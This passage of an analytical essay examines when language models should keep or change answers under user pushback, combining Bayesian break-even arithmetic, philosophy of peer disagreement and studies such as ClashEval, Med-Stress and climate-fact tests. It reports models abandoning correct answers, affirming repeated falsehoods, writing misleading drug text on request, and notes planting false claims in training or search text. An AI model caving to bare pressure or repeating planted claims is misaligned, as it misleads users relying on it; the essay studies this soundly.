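This is positive when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. Qwen3-4B started at 66.0% accuracy on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions from many subjects. Its correction rate was 43.2% and its cave rate was 13.6%, so the formula gives $0.34 \times 0.432 - 0.66 \times 0.136 \approx 0.057$, the 5.7-point gain already described. Its break-even accuracy, $c/(c+k)$, was 76%. If the model had started above that level with the same two rates, the challenges would have lowered its accuracy.

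The condition can also be written as $c/k > a/(1-a)$, which resembles Bayes' theorem. The right side is the odds that the first answer is correct. The left side is a likelihood ratio for the model's changes of mind. It is the rate at which the model switches to the correct answer when its first answer is wrong, divided by the rate at which it abandons a correct first answer. For Qwen3-4B this ratio was 3.2 and the odds were 1.9, so its changes raised accuracy on balance.

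This version also gives the best general argument for firmness in strong models. If a model is right 95% of the time, its correction rate must be more than 19 times its cave rate for changing its answers to raise its accuracy. If it caves on 2% of its right answers, it must correct 38% of its wrong ones to break even. The more accurate a model is on a type of question, the more selective its changes have to be.

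Finding $a$, $c$ and $k$ requires counting the changed answers, so the rule summarizes the effect of pushback, although Lee describes it as predicting that effect. It could predict the effect on new questions only if the rates from one set of questions held on another, and in this study they did not. Qwen3-4B scored 85.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Its rates from MMLU implied that pushback would lower that score by 5.6 points, but the score rose by 3.9 points because the model abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers and corrected 49.6% of its wrong ones. A developer therefore needs to measure these rates separately for each type of question.

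### Room to reason

Reply length made a large difference. In the table, short replies have at most 96 tokens and long replies at most 1,024. The other rates determine the break-even column.

| Model and questions | Reply | Accuracy at first | Cave rate | Correction rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | Short | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | 59% | −1.3 points |
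| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | Long | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | Short | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | 63% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | Long | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | 77% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | Short | 85.9% | 3.6% | 21.3% | 86% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | Long | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | 93% | +3.9 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC-Challenge | Long | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | 74% | −1.2 points |

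All three gains for the Qwen models are statistically significant, but the only significant loss is Qwen3-8B's with short replies. Longer replies mostly raised the correction rate and had much less effect on caving, so a test that cuts replies short makes pushback look worse than it is. A test that allows no reasoning can also make a model look firmer than it is. OLMo-2 7B never changed an answer in such a test, but with full replies on MMLU it abandoned 19.7% of its correct answers.

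Lee's program sent the same objection after every answer, right or wrong, so the objection had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and provided no evidence about whether the answer was correct. The improvement must have come from the reasoning that followed. The models had first answered without reasoning, and the objection gave them their first chance to work through the question. Lee used only one wording, so it is unclear whether a neutral request to think again would have worked as well. Models that already reason before they answer probably have less to gain.

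Qwen3-4B's confidence in its first answer already predicted fairly well whether it would cave. With long replies, when one right answer it abandoned and one it kept were picked at random, the abandoned answer had the lower confidence about 80% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Because the model already tended to keep the answers it was sure of, a probability rule would mainly affect the confident right answers that it abandoned anyway. (OLMo-2 7B abandoned a similar share of its confident right answers.) The rule would also block corrections of confident wrong answers, and Lee doesn't report how many of those there were.

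Lee also tried to make the models firm only where they were right. The vector that stopped Qwen3-4B from caving also stopped nearly all correction, so he applied it only where a separate predictor predicted that the first answer was correct. In some versions, he also pushed the model to change its other answers. The predictor ranked a right answer above a wrong one 81% of the time, but using it raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when Lee used the answer key instead. For Qwen3-8B, the gains were at most 1.0 point with the predictor and 1.5 with the answer key. Instructing Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

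Better results may be possible, because Lee tested steering in the Qwen models on answers given without reasoning. In another experiment, he trained a classifier on the models' wrong answers to tell which ones they would correct, then used it to predict which right answers they would abandon. The classifier worked when replies were short, as if the models had a single tendency to change their answers. With long replies, it added nothing to what confidence predicted. A model that works through the question may therefore be able to correct its errors without giving up its right answers, which a general increase in firmness can't achieve.

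The models in these experiments were small and ran in a compressed form. A more serious limit for this question is that the user never gave a reason. The results show what happens when a model gets a second chance, but not whether it would accept the pharmacist's explanation and reject a conspiracy theorist's.

### A probability rule tested on documents

An older experiment, *ClashEval*, did supply competing answers. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They then altered copies of the documents, for example by multiplying a dose by a factor from 0.1 to 10. To do well, a model had to reject the altered answers but accept the correct ones when its own answer was wrong.

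When its own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time. Across the questions, models rejected false values more often the further these were from the truth. For example, when asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document, while the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted documents that gave 30 or 45 mg, but kept its answer of 20 mg when documents gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Models also followed documents less when their own answer had a higher probability.

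Wu and colleagues used this second pattern to build a correction. The model answers once without the document and once with it, and a program computes the average token probability of each answer. The program keeps the answer from memory if it has the higher probability, and otherwise uses the answer based on the document. Comparing raw probabilities is unfair, because answers based on a document nearly always get very high probabilities, while those from memory spread across the whole range. An improved version compares percentiles, which measure how high each answer ranks among others of its own kind. The table shows the results before and after this improved correction.

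| Model | Accuracy | Wrongly followed the document | Wrongly kept its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% → 75.4% | 30.4% → 10.7% | 2.1% → 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.9% → 70.1% | 31.3% → 11.0% | 2.8% → 14.7% |
| Llama-3 | 50.0% → 64.9% | 26.4% → 11.1% | 2.1% → 18.8% |

This is good evidence that probabilities help settle conflicts. Randomly replacing GPT-4o's final answers with its answers from memory, until it wrongly kept 8.5% of them, gave an accuracy of only 57.5%. But the correction also made GPT-4o four times as likely to keep a wrong answer, and Llama-3 nine times as likely.

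Whether the correction helps overall depends on how often the document is right when it conflicts with the model. The percentages in the table give equal weight to cases where only the model was right and cases where only the document was. For GPT-4o, the correction reduced the error of following a wrong document by 19.7 points and increased the error of rejecting a right one by 6.4. It would therefore break even if documents were right about three times as often as the model when the two conflict, and do harm if they were right more often than that. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their test contains more false documents than ordinary use would. A tool that consults a reliable drug reference could easily exceed the break-even ratio.

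The probabilities were also much better calibrated for some subjects than for others. GPT-4o's answers about drug doses had an average token probability of 0.82 but were right only 58% of the time, and its answers about names averaged 0.85 but were right 45% of the time. For Olympic records the probabilities were too low, averaging 0.50 when 63% of the answers were right. On recent news the average was 0.47, which was low enough to warn a reader but still far too high, since only 9% of the answers were right. For drug doses, a probability of 0.82 means odds of 4.5 to 1 in favour of the model's answer, while the real odds were about 1.4 to 1. A challenge with a likelihood ratio of 2 against the answer should therefore change it, but a model that relied on its own probabilities would keep it.

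All of these models have successors, so we can infer little about current ones from the size of the effects. Documents also differ from users, who can insist, claim a profession or answer questions. But with newer models and with users, a probability rule still reduces one kind of error and increases the other, and the answer probability alone isn't enough to determine which kind is more common.

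### The charge of begging the question

Another objection, this one of principle, is that dismissing the pharmacist because her figure conflicts with the model's own probable answer seems to assume that the answer is right, which is the point in dispute. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, calls the relevant principle Independence. When I judge how much weight to give the opinion of someone who disagrees with me, I should not rely on the reasoning behind my disputed belief. Otherwise I could reason that my belief is true, so she must be wrong this time, and ignore her however reliable she usually is. Christensen points out that a layperson could dismiss a whole field of experts this way.

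In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) shows what is wrong with this by imagining two friends who judge a long series of horse races. They begin with no reason to think either is better at it, and nobody tells them the results. Suppose one of them decides that, whenever they disagree, she is 70% likely to be right. After many disagreements, she should be extremely confident that she has the better record, and hence that she is the better judge. But she has only compared her opinions with his. Elga calls it absurd to become confident this way, and it would be just as absurd if she really had judged the races better.

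A developer can easily make the same mistake with a chatbot. They might have the model review its own logs and mark each disputed answer right or wrong. If the model mostly confirms its earlier answers, users will appear to be wrong in nearly every dispute, and the developer may take that as a reason to make the model even firmer.

Bayes' theorem does not break the principle. It lets the model's confidence count against the user through the prior odds, but the likelihood ratio must come from something other than that confidence, because it compares how often people would make the challenge if they were right with how often they would make it if they were wrong. If two friends are each right 95% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and they disagree, one friend's answer gives odds of 19 to 1 in its favor and the other's gives a likelihood ratio of 19 against it. The result is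 even odds, as conciliationism recommends for peers.

A model violates Independence if it counts its confidence in its answer twice. Suppose it starts at 95% and estimates that a pharmacist's correction has a likelihood ratio of 50 against its answer. It then reasons that her dose is probably wrong, so she is probably not a pharmacist, and lowers the ratio to 5. It ends up at 79% when it should be at 28%. The model may doubt her profession, since anyone can claim it, but it should include the chance of a false claim in its first estimate of the ratio and not raise that chance because her dose contradicts its answer.

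Elga's own rule also allows confidence to count. He holds that my probability of being right should equal what I would have expected before thinking the question through, given the circumstances of the disagreement. Those circumstances can include how confident each of us was and how absurd each of us finds the other's answer. If I calculate that we each owe $28 for a modest dinner and my friend calculates $280, I may favour my own figure, because I would have expected to be right in a dispute where her answer struck me as insane. Likewise, a model may count the 0.97 probability it gave an answer as a reason to keep that answer, provided that such answers have usually proved right in disputes of this kind.

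Bayes' theorem multiplies odds by likelihood ratios, so the order of the evidence doesn't affect the result. This is a practical advantage over averaging the two parties' opinions. Wilson (2010), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, argues that in Elga's framework the result can depend on whether one considers the disagreement before or after other evidence. Averaging has this problem. Suppose a model is at 99% and a user at 50%, and a document then appears that is ten times as probable if the model's answer is false as if it is true. If they average first, they get 74.5%, and the document lowers this to 23%. If both read the document first, they fall to 91% and 9%, and the average is 50%.

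### When a reliable method justifies firmness

Critics of Independence point to cases where firmness seems obviously right. One is a variant of the restaurant bill case that Christensen discusses. I work out our shares on paper, check the result several times with a tested calculator, and get $43 every time. My friend appears to do the same and announces $45. Most people feel that I should barely change my mind, even though the only sign that something is wrong with my friend is that she disagrees with me.

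Christensen replies that I can hold firm here without relying on my calculation. Two people who both check this carefully almost never get different answers, so something strange must have happened. One of us may be drunk, joking or lying. I can rule out most of these explanations for myself but not for her, so the fault is more likely hers. I could have reasoned this way before I saw the bill, so the argument doesn't depend on my answer. This reasoning wouldn't work in the original case, where we each did the sum once in our heads, because an ordinary slip by either of us would explain the difference.

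This gives models a useful test. In the Moon landing case, the model's answer rests on many separate checks, and the most likely explanations for the user's claim are a mistake or a joke. In the pharmacist case, the text the model learned from may describe patients with healthy kidneys, which would explain the disagreement without the user being dishonest or confused. In the minority-theory case, the user is a competent scientist who disagrees for reasons other competent scientists share. Christensen stresses that controversial questions are nothing like $2+2$, where people practically never disagree, so the permission to stand firm does not cover them.

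Philosophers still argue over how to state Independence. *From Independence to Conciliationism*, an "obituary" for the argument, grants that anyone who accepts the principle seems forced to conciliate with peers. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) gives counterexamples to the principle and defends a revised version. Trick questions suggest why some revision may be needed. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. A model answers that the ball costs 5 cents, and a user insists on 10. The model can identify the trap as it works out the answer, since a 10-cent ball would make the bat cost $1.10 and the total $1.20. It seems fair to count this against the user's answer, even though it is part of the disputed reasoning, because it explains why a sensible person would get the question wrong.

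### Kelly's reply

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly rejects the demand to set one's reasoning aside. He imagines two peers with the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20% for some claim. One judges it correctly and settles on 20%, while the other misjudges it and settles on 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that they should give up equal ground when only one has made a mistake. The answer would then depend only on their two opinions and not on the original evidence.

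Kelly now thinks that both the original evidence and other people's opinions of it should count, though he once argued that this would count the same evidence twice. His example is a mathematician who has a valid proof that every colleague independently rejects. She should become less confident, since she can't be certain that she is the one who has judged it correctly, but the proof still deserves weight because it is very strong evidence. Kelly adds that people who judge the evidence correctly are usually better justified in thinking they have done so than people who misjudge it, so the two sides of a dispute may not be equally justified.

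Christensen has a good answer to the first part. Independence governs only the response to the disagreement, so the other evidence still counts. The peer who started at 80% misread that evidence, and it still gives him a reason to go lower. The peer who started at 20% responded sensibly to misleading evidence. Christensen agrees that an outsider who saw the evidence and both opinions should end up below 50%. But the peer who was right can't count her own opinion as a second check on her reasoning, just as a model doesn't gain evidence by repeating its answer.

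Kelly's second point may well be true of people, but it gives little support to holding firm because an answer is probable. If the better justification belongs to whoever has judged the evidence correctly, a model has it only when it has judged correctly. The rule applies to every answer above the threshold, so a wrong answer at 0.97 gets the same protection as a right one, and the probability can't be used to tell them apart.

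Kelly also assumes that both sides have the same evidence and have explained their reasoning to each other. He likens this to opening up two thermometers that disagree to see how each produced its reading. When he doesn't know why the other person disagrees, he accepts that it is reasonable to give both views equal weight until he learns more. Most disputes with a chatbot start this way. The pharmacist, for example, has seen patient results that the model has not. So Kelly's position supports a model that sets out its evidence, asks for the user's and then holds to whatever the combined evidence supports, but not one that refuses to reconsider because its first answer was probable.

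### The model's past record

The best reply to the charge of begging the question is the model's record. Suppose a developer has checked thousands of the model's earlier answers against reliable outside sources and found that those it gave a probability of 0.97 were right 97% of the time. This evidence doesn't depend on the answer now in dispute. Elga and Christensen both allow such evidence, and Kelly treats past performance as independent grounds for preferring one view to another. A model with this record starts from well-supported odds of 32 to 1, so it isn't dismissing the user for disagreeing.

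This reply succeeds, but it justifies only the starting odds. The model's record must also cover answers like the one in dispute. In the example of 1,000 answers, the record correctly put the model's accuracy at 95%, yet the model was right in 79% of disputes with ordinary users and 28% of those with careful ones. People don't choose at random which answers to dispute, so a record of all answers can be badly misleading about the disputed ones. GPT-4o's results in *ClashEval* also showed that a model's record on general knowledge doesn't establish its accuracy on drug doses.

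The source of the answer key also matters. If the key comes from the same encyclopaedias and web pages as the training text, the model will be marked correct when it repeats their errors, and the record will overstate its accuracy. A better record would cover disputes later settled by independent means, sorted by subject and by the kind of grounds the user gave. It would show how often the model was right in each kind of dispute, a rate that already reflects how reliable the users were. A developer could then see whether a threshold of 0.9 protects accuracy when a user simply denies the answer, and whether it still does when the user names a specific mistake.

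## Fabricated and fringe claims made in conversation

A model loses nothing by keeping its correct answer when a user simply insists on something false, and such disputes are the best case for standing firm because an answer is probable. The user in the Moon case can repeat that NASA faked the landings, praise the model's open mind or lose patience with it, but none of this is evidence about whether anyone walked on the Moon.

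### Why insistence should not move a model

Flattery and anger have a likelihood ratio of about 1, meaning that users are about as likely to show them when a claim is false as when it is true. The same applies to repeating a claim that the model has already taken into account. Persistence might be weak evidence for a claim, since some people insist because they have checked, but conspiracy theorists are at least as persistent as experts such as pharmacists.

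The way models work gives another argument for firmness. A conversation doesn't change a model's parameters, so the next user gets the same model unless the developer later trains on that conversation. But the user does add to the text that comes before the next answer, and a claim that already appears there twenty times is easy to generate again. In Tran's experiment, which separated the user's disagreement from the wrong answer the user proposed, the proposed answer had almost all of the effect on short factual questions. So a model can take up a false claim largely because the claim is in the text. The claim also stays there after the user drops it, and *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) therefore treats recovery from a withdrawn falsehood as a separate ability that needs its own test.

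*AI models and their "knowledge" of climate change* (2026), a post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, describes how its author moved a model away from the mainstream account by giving it alternative sources. The author calls this a temporary success, complains that individual users cannot make it permanent, and wants the US government to use its purchasing power and regulation instead. A defender of firmness would see the limit on users as a safeguard, because it keeps one user's chosen sources from changing the climate science that everyone else gets. But it also prevents sound corrections from lasting, including the pharmacist's, which is lost when she closes the window. Nor does it protect against someone who plants a claim in the training text before any conversation begins.

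### Fifty repetitions of a false statement

Researchers at the University of Arizona tested how much repeating a claim can sway a model, in a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*. They wrote 100 false statements, ranging from obvious nonsense to claims about obscure subjects, and repeated them up to 50 times within a conversation. They tested seven models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini; Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro; Meta's Llama 3 70B; and DeepSeek-R1. All are old, and the newest, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025.

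GPT-3.5 did worst, affirming false statements in 12.3% of its replies, according to Digital Trends. It accepted 4 of the 100 statements at first and 18 after 50 repetitions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 0.08%. Digital Trends reports four errors for it, which matches that rate if each statement drew 50 replies, or 5,000 in total. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed below 1%, and DeepSeek-R1 was at about 1%. Repetition alone therefore rarely led most of these models to affirm false statements.

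When the researchers replaced simple repetition with increasingly argumentative messages, most models held up fairly well, but DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1% to 22.2%. Some of that rise may not be real, because DeepSeek-R1 often answered with sarcasm or satire, which the researchers could not classify reliably and which can look like agreement when read literally. University of Arizona News (2026) attributes the model's poor result mostly to these answers.

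Some models switched between accepting and rejecting the same statement, which the researchers call reverberation. Marvin Slepian, the cardiologist who was the study's senior author, points out that a person relying on such a model for a critical decision would get an answer that depends on when they asked. The affirmation rate under repetition was at least twelve times as high for GPT-3.5 as for GPT-4o, which counts against his other claim, that the same flaws remain unfixed after three years of work.

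The researchers also gave the models a fresh chance to reconsider their errors. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of theirs, while GPT-3.5 corrected 32% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four. In the first four models, the conversation had evidently changed their answers without erasing what they had learned.

### Why obscure subjects give way more easily

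All seven models accepted more false statements about obscure subjects, which have relatively little information online. University of Arizona News takes this to imply that more training data on a topic makes a model more resistant to misinformation about it. This fits the mechanism described earlier, in which frequent statements get high probabilities. A simple calculation shows how the two results could be related. Suppose a model gives a well-known fact a probability of 99% and an obscure one 60%, with only one rival answer in each case, and wrongly treats every repetition of the rival as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. The obscure fact starts at odds of 1.5 to 1 and falls below 50% probability at the fifth repetition, while the well-known fact starts at 99 to 1 and takes 49 repetitions to fall that far.

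By the same calculation, a rule that makes the model keep any answer with a probability above 0.9 would protect the well-known fact, which hardly needs it, but anyone could still overturn the obscure one by repeating a falsehood five times. To protect obscure facts, a developer has to stop the model from treating repetition as evidence at all, which no probability threshold does.

Resistance that comes from the amount of text would protect popular misconceptions as well as popular truths. The Arizona test could not have detected this, because every statement the researchers repeated was false. Yielding more readily can be appropriate on obscure subjects, where a model's answers are less likely to be right and the user is more likely to be one of the few people who know better. A good reason should therefore sway it more on those subjects. The fault in these conversations was that the models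 changed their answers without being given a reason.

### Correct answers that models gave up

Doctors and patients would want a model to keep a correct diagnosis when someone merely pressures it to change its answer. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, tested this with Med-Stress, a set of clinical dialogues that put increasing pressure on a correct diagnosis with each turn. Across nine leading models, skill at diagnosis did not guarantee stability, and several models had large gaps between the two. A hospital that chose a model by its medical exam score could therefore get one that drops correct diagnoses under pressure.

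Xiao and colleagues also tried two remedies, assigning the model a role at the time of use and training it further to resist pressure unless there is evidence. The extra training nearly eliminated changes of belief. This is desirable when the first diagnosis is right and the pressure comes without evidence, but a model that ignored everything users said would get the same result.

Knowing a fact does not prevent a model from writing the opposite on request. *When Helpfulness Backfires* used pairs of brand and generic names for the same drug, which the tested models could match almost perfectly. The researchers then asked for misleading text that made sense only if the two names meant different drugs. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. When told they could refuse, GPT-4o refused 31 of the 50 and GPT-4 refused 32. These are old models, and the test measures obedience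 more than persuasion. But the results give one reason why a high probability might fail to protect an answer. A model may treat a user's insistence as an instruction when it should be assessing the user's claim.

The most widely reported figures come from *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which UNESCO and University College London released on 16 November 2026 at the COP31 climate conference in Türkiye. In one experiment, researchers challenged 15 models on established climate claims that the models had first answered correctly, starting with simple disagreement and moving on to claimed expertise and fabricated evidence. Down To Earth's *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points and that every model gave way to all three kinds of simulated user: a self-described climate scientist, a policy adviser and a sceptic.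 The first objection, which came without credentials or evidence, produced about 80% of the concessions.

News outlets disagree about what the 80% means. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* reports that models abandoned correct facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed. That cannot be right if accuracy fell by only 31 to 35 points. allAfrica (2026), carrying a UN News story on the report, describes the figure as a share of the answers that changed, as does Down To Earth. On that reading, the first objection lowered accuracy by roughly 25 to 28 points.

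This is still a large loss, and it is very good evidence for some kind of firmness, because the user had only disagreed. By the time the researchers used false credentials and fabricated evidence, the answers that were easiest to dislodge had already changed, so the result doesn't prove that these tactics are harmless. In a separate single-exchange test, a false claim attributed to a climate scientist lowered accuracy by up to 12.9 points.

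### False reasons and disputed evidence

Critics of firmness say a model should judge the user's reasons and ignore the pressure. This works only as well as the model can judge reasons. In the climate report, the best models answered 88 to 96% of questions about established climate knowledge correctly, but the strongest were only 71 to 77% accurate at telling whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim.

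Suppose a model is right 92% of the time from memory and 74% of the time when it judges evidence. The odds that its first answer is right are 11.5 to 1. If it judges evidence equally well whether that answer is right or wrong, its verdict that a passage contradicts the answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8. The odds fall to about 4 to 1, so the first answer is still right about 80% of the time. This rough estimate assumes that the passage is genuine, which a user's often isn't. Still, it gives a model that recalls facts better than it judges evidence a reasonable basis for being slow to let its own judgment overturn what it recalls. The argument weakens as models get better at judging evidence.

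Experiments with written rebuttals suggest that models respond to the quality of an argument, but not nearly enough. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models were less likely to accept a counterargument when their first answer was right, and the rebuttals that persuaded them were better reasoned on average. But rebuttals with more reasoning were more persuasive whether or not the reasoning was correct. Depending on the kind of rebuttal, DeepSeek-V3 gave up between 27% and 70% of its right answers and between 60% and 97% of its wrong ones. More persuasive rebuttals made the model less selective about which answers it gave up. The least persuasive kind was 2.2 times as effective against wrong answers as against right ones, while the most persuasive kind was only 1.4 times as effective.

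The effect of false reasons also builds up over a long conversation, so a test that ends after one challenge would miss it. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) reports accuracy drops of up to 47% over extended exchanges, and finds that models given persuasive but false justifications began to change their own reasoning to fit them.

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do better when they have the evidence in front of them. It used 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, a report that Congress requires and in which experts rate their confidence in each finding. The study asked 19 open models of up to 32 billion parameters whether the experts' confidence in each claim was very high, high, medium or low. In some versions, a simulated user then argued for a rating at the wrong end of the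 scale by stating a belief, expressing doubt or citing unnamed researchers.

When the models had only the claim to go on, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 52.9% without pressure to 4.3% when the user cited researchers. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell only from 31.8% to 28.3% under the same pressure, but it fell to 14.7% when the user expressed doubt. Different kinds of pressure without evidence worked on different models, so a developer who tests only one kind can get a misleading result.

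Koneru and colleagues then added parts of the assessment to the prompt. The table shows accuracy when the user cited researchers.

| Model | Claim only | Evidence added | Research gaps also added | Experts' explanation of their rating also added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |
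| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

Evidence helped two of the models but seems to have hurt the other two, Gemma and Llama, which did even worse after reading about gaps in the research. The experts took those gaps into account when they chose their rating, so a user who says that the evidence is limited adds nothing new. Gemma and Llama apparently counted the gaps a second time. This is a problem for anyone who wants models to be candid about uncertainty, since an honest list of open questions made it easier for these two models to accept the false claim.

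The last column is the most worrying because the four models were wrong in roughly half of the cases even though they could have copied the answer. The experts' explanation normally states the rating in the same words as the answer options. Some of these errors may again come from the models following instructions, because the user's message ended with a request to rate the claim "accordingly". The models are also small, and the test covers one subject and one round of pressure.

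The same experiment shows why a rule based on probability must use the probability from before the challenge. Qwen2.5-32B put nearly all of its probability on a single rating in every condition, even when the user had pushed it to a wrong one. When it was given only the claim and the user cited researchers, it was right 36% of the time. A rule that used the probability after the user's message would have led the model to keep the wrong ratings the user had pushed it to.

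### Basic facts under sustained pressure

If a high probability were enough to keep an answer in place, nobody could talk a model out of 2 + 2 = 4. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested this with five propositions: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that people landed on the Moon and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The study covered eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. In each conversation, the model first rejected a false statement. The tester then applied social pressure or raised general doubts about what a model can know, adapting each step to the model's last reply. The tester never offered evidence against the proposition itself.

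Sokol and colleagues found that models gave up each of these five propositions in at least some conversations, although some newer models held out longer and resisted pressure that had worked on their predecessors. The researchers conclude that the propositions did not function as core beliefs, meaning commitments that a person protects even when they can't answer the argument against them. They do not claim that models have no core beliefs.

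The models' first replies were correct and concerned extremely well-documented subjects, but whatever probability the models initially gave these answers did not keep them from abandoning them. A developer who wants a model to stand firm in such cases has to add that protection through training or an explicit rule.

A model can trust what it has learned about the shape of the Earth even though it learned it from text and cannot inspect the Earth itself, just as a historian can trust that the Battle of Waterloo happened though she wasn't there. Text is good evidence when the people behind it checked the claim separately, as they did for the shape of the Earth. The objection that a model has only read about something also applies equally to every fact it has learned, so it gives the model no reason to drop this one in particular.

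The study does not establish how often ordinary users would succeed. Sokol and colleagues chose the conversations they print as illustrations and warn that these do not show how often any approach works. Testers using their method also search for a failure and stop when they find one. Suppose each line of attack had an independent 2% chance of success. A tester who tried 50 would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.98^{50}$), while a user who tried one would nearly always fail. The higher figure matters too, because a propagandist can keep trying and publish only the conversation that worked.

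The definition of failure is also broad, covering a model that openly suspends judgement as well as one that endorses the falsehood. Under sustained pressure, for example, GPT-4o described accepting the false Moon claim as "reasonable" without asserting that it was true. Suspending judgement still serves a reader badly if they want to know whether people landed on the Moon, but it is a milder failure than asserting that the Earth is flat.

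### How firm recent models are

Older tests left the impression that almost any objection works. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), ten models challenged on seven classification tasks changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by 17%. Alnasser and colleagues provide a more recent picture, from September 2026. They put 2,310 scripted challenges to each of 14 models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and several small open models, and collected 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. (Another model sorted the replies into these four categories. It agreed with a human expert about 71% of the time, and two human experts agreed with each other about as often, so the figures are approximate.)

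Models varied widely. Grok 4.1 and the Qwen models kept their claims in roughly nine replies out of ten, 25 to 28 percentage points above the average. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B kept theirs in about four out of ten or fewer, 24 to 31 points below the average. Size and general ability don't explain this, since the small Qwen2.5-7B dropped its claim in only about 1.8% of replies, close to GPT-5.2's 0.8%. Alnasser and colleagues attribute the pattern to choices in training. Developers can evidently make a model about as firm as they like, at least against scripted objections.

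GPT-5.2 rarely dropped a claim altogether, but it did respond to users' objections. When a user said that its advice could cause real harm, it kept its claim unchanged 24.5 percentage points less often than usual, so it must mostly have qualified its advice instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 19.9 points more often than usual. Either response could be right, depending on the advice.

When users disputed health advice, 57% of replies referred them to an outside expert or source. That suits most patients, but a pharmacist gains little from being referred to another pharmacist.

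We can't tell from the 65% rate whether the answers were held too firmly or not firmly enough, because the script sent the same objections to right and wrong answers. Alnasser and colleagues checked the first answers to the factual questions and found about 96% of them correct, so nearly every change of answer there would have been a mistake. But explanations and advice have no single correct answer to check against. Even on factual questions, the rate of firmness is a poor measure of accuracy. For example, two models might each give 960 right answers and 40 wrong ones. One keeps the 960 and corrects the 40. The other changes 40 right answers to wrong ones and keeps the 40 that were already wrong. Both keep 96% of their answers, but the first ends up 100% accurate and the second 92%.

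Firmness on its own can mean little. *Comparing ChatGPT and GPT-4 performance in USMLE soft skill assessments* reports an early test in which researchers asked 80 medical licensing exam questions and followed every answer with "are you sure?" GPT-4 kept all 72 of its right answers and all 8 of its wrong ones. ChatGPT gave up 40 of its 50 right answers and corrected 14 of its 30 wrong ones, which left it with 24 right answers. GPT-4 was clearly the more useful model, but nothing in its replies shows that it reconsidered any of its answers.

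The other case is Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model in the climate assessment study. Given only the claim, it was right 54.2% of the time whether or not the user cited researchers, while the accuracy of far larger models fell sharply when the user did. The experts had rated 53.9% of the claims "high", so the model probably gave that answer to almost everything, which would explain why the user's citations didn't affect its accuracy.

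How well a model resists one kind of challenge is also a poor guide to how well it resists another. Qwen2.5-7B dropped its claim in only 1.8% of replies to Alnasser and colleagues' objections, but its accuracy fell from 50.5% to 7.4% when Koneru and colleagues' user cited researchers, so it must have lost at least 85% of the ratings it had right. One notable difference among many between the tests is that the scripted objections told the model it was wrong without proposing another answer, while the user who cited researchers named a rating. In Tran's experiment, a proposed answer did nearly all of the damage. People who spread a fabricated or fringe claim nearly always state it, so a developer who measures firmness with bare objections will overestimate how well a model resists such claims.

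## False claims planted in training text and search results

Someone who wants a model to repeat a false claim can, instead of arguing with it, publish the claim on many websites and wait for a developer to train a model on those pages or for a chatbot to find them in a search. If enough of the pages get into the training text, the false claim becomes the model's probable answer. A model that stands firm because its answer is probable will then repeat the false claim even when a user correctly objects.

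Weighing the objection by Bayes' theorem doesn't solve this, because the planted text has already distorted the starting odds. In the earlier example, an objection with a likelihood ratio of 5 lowered a model's confidence from 95% to 79%. If the model's answer is a planted claim, and only one in ten such claims is true, its confidence after the objection should be about 2%.

### Two routes to an answer

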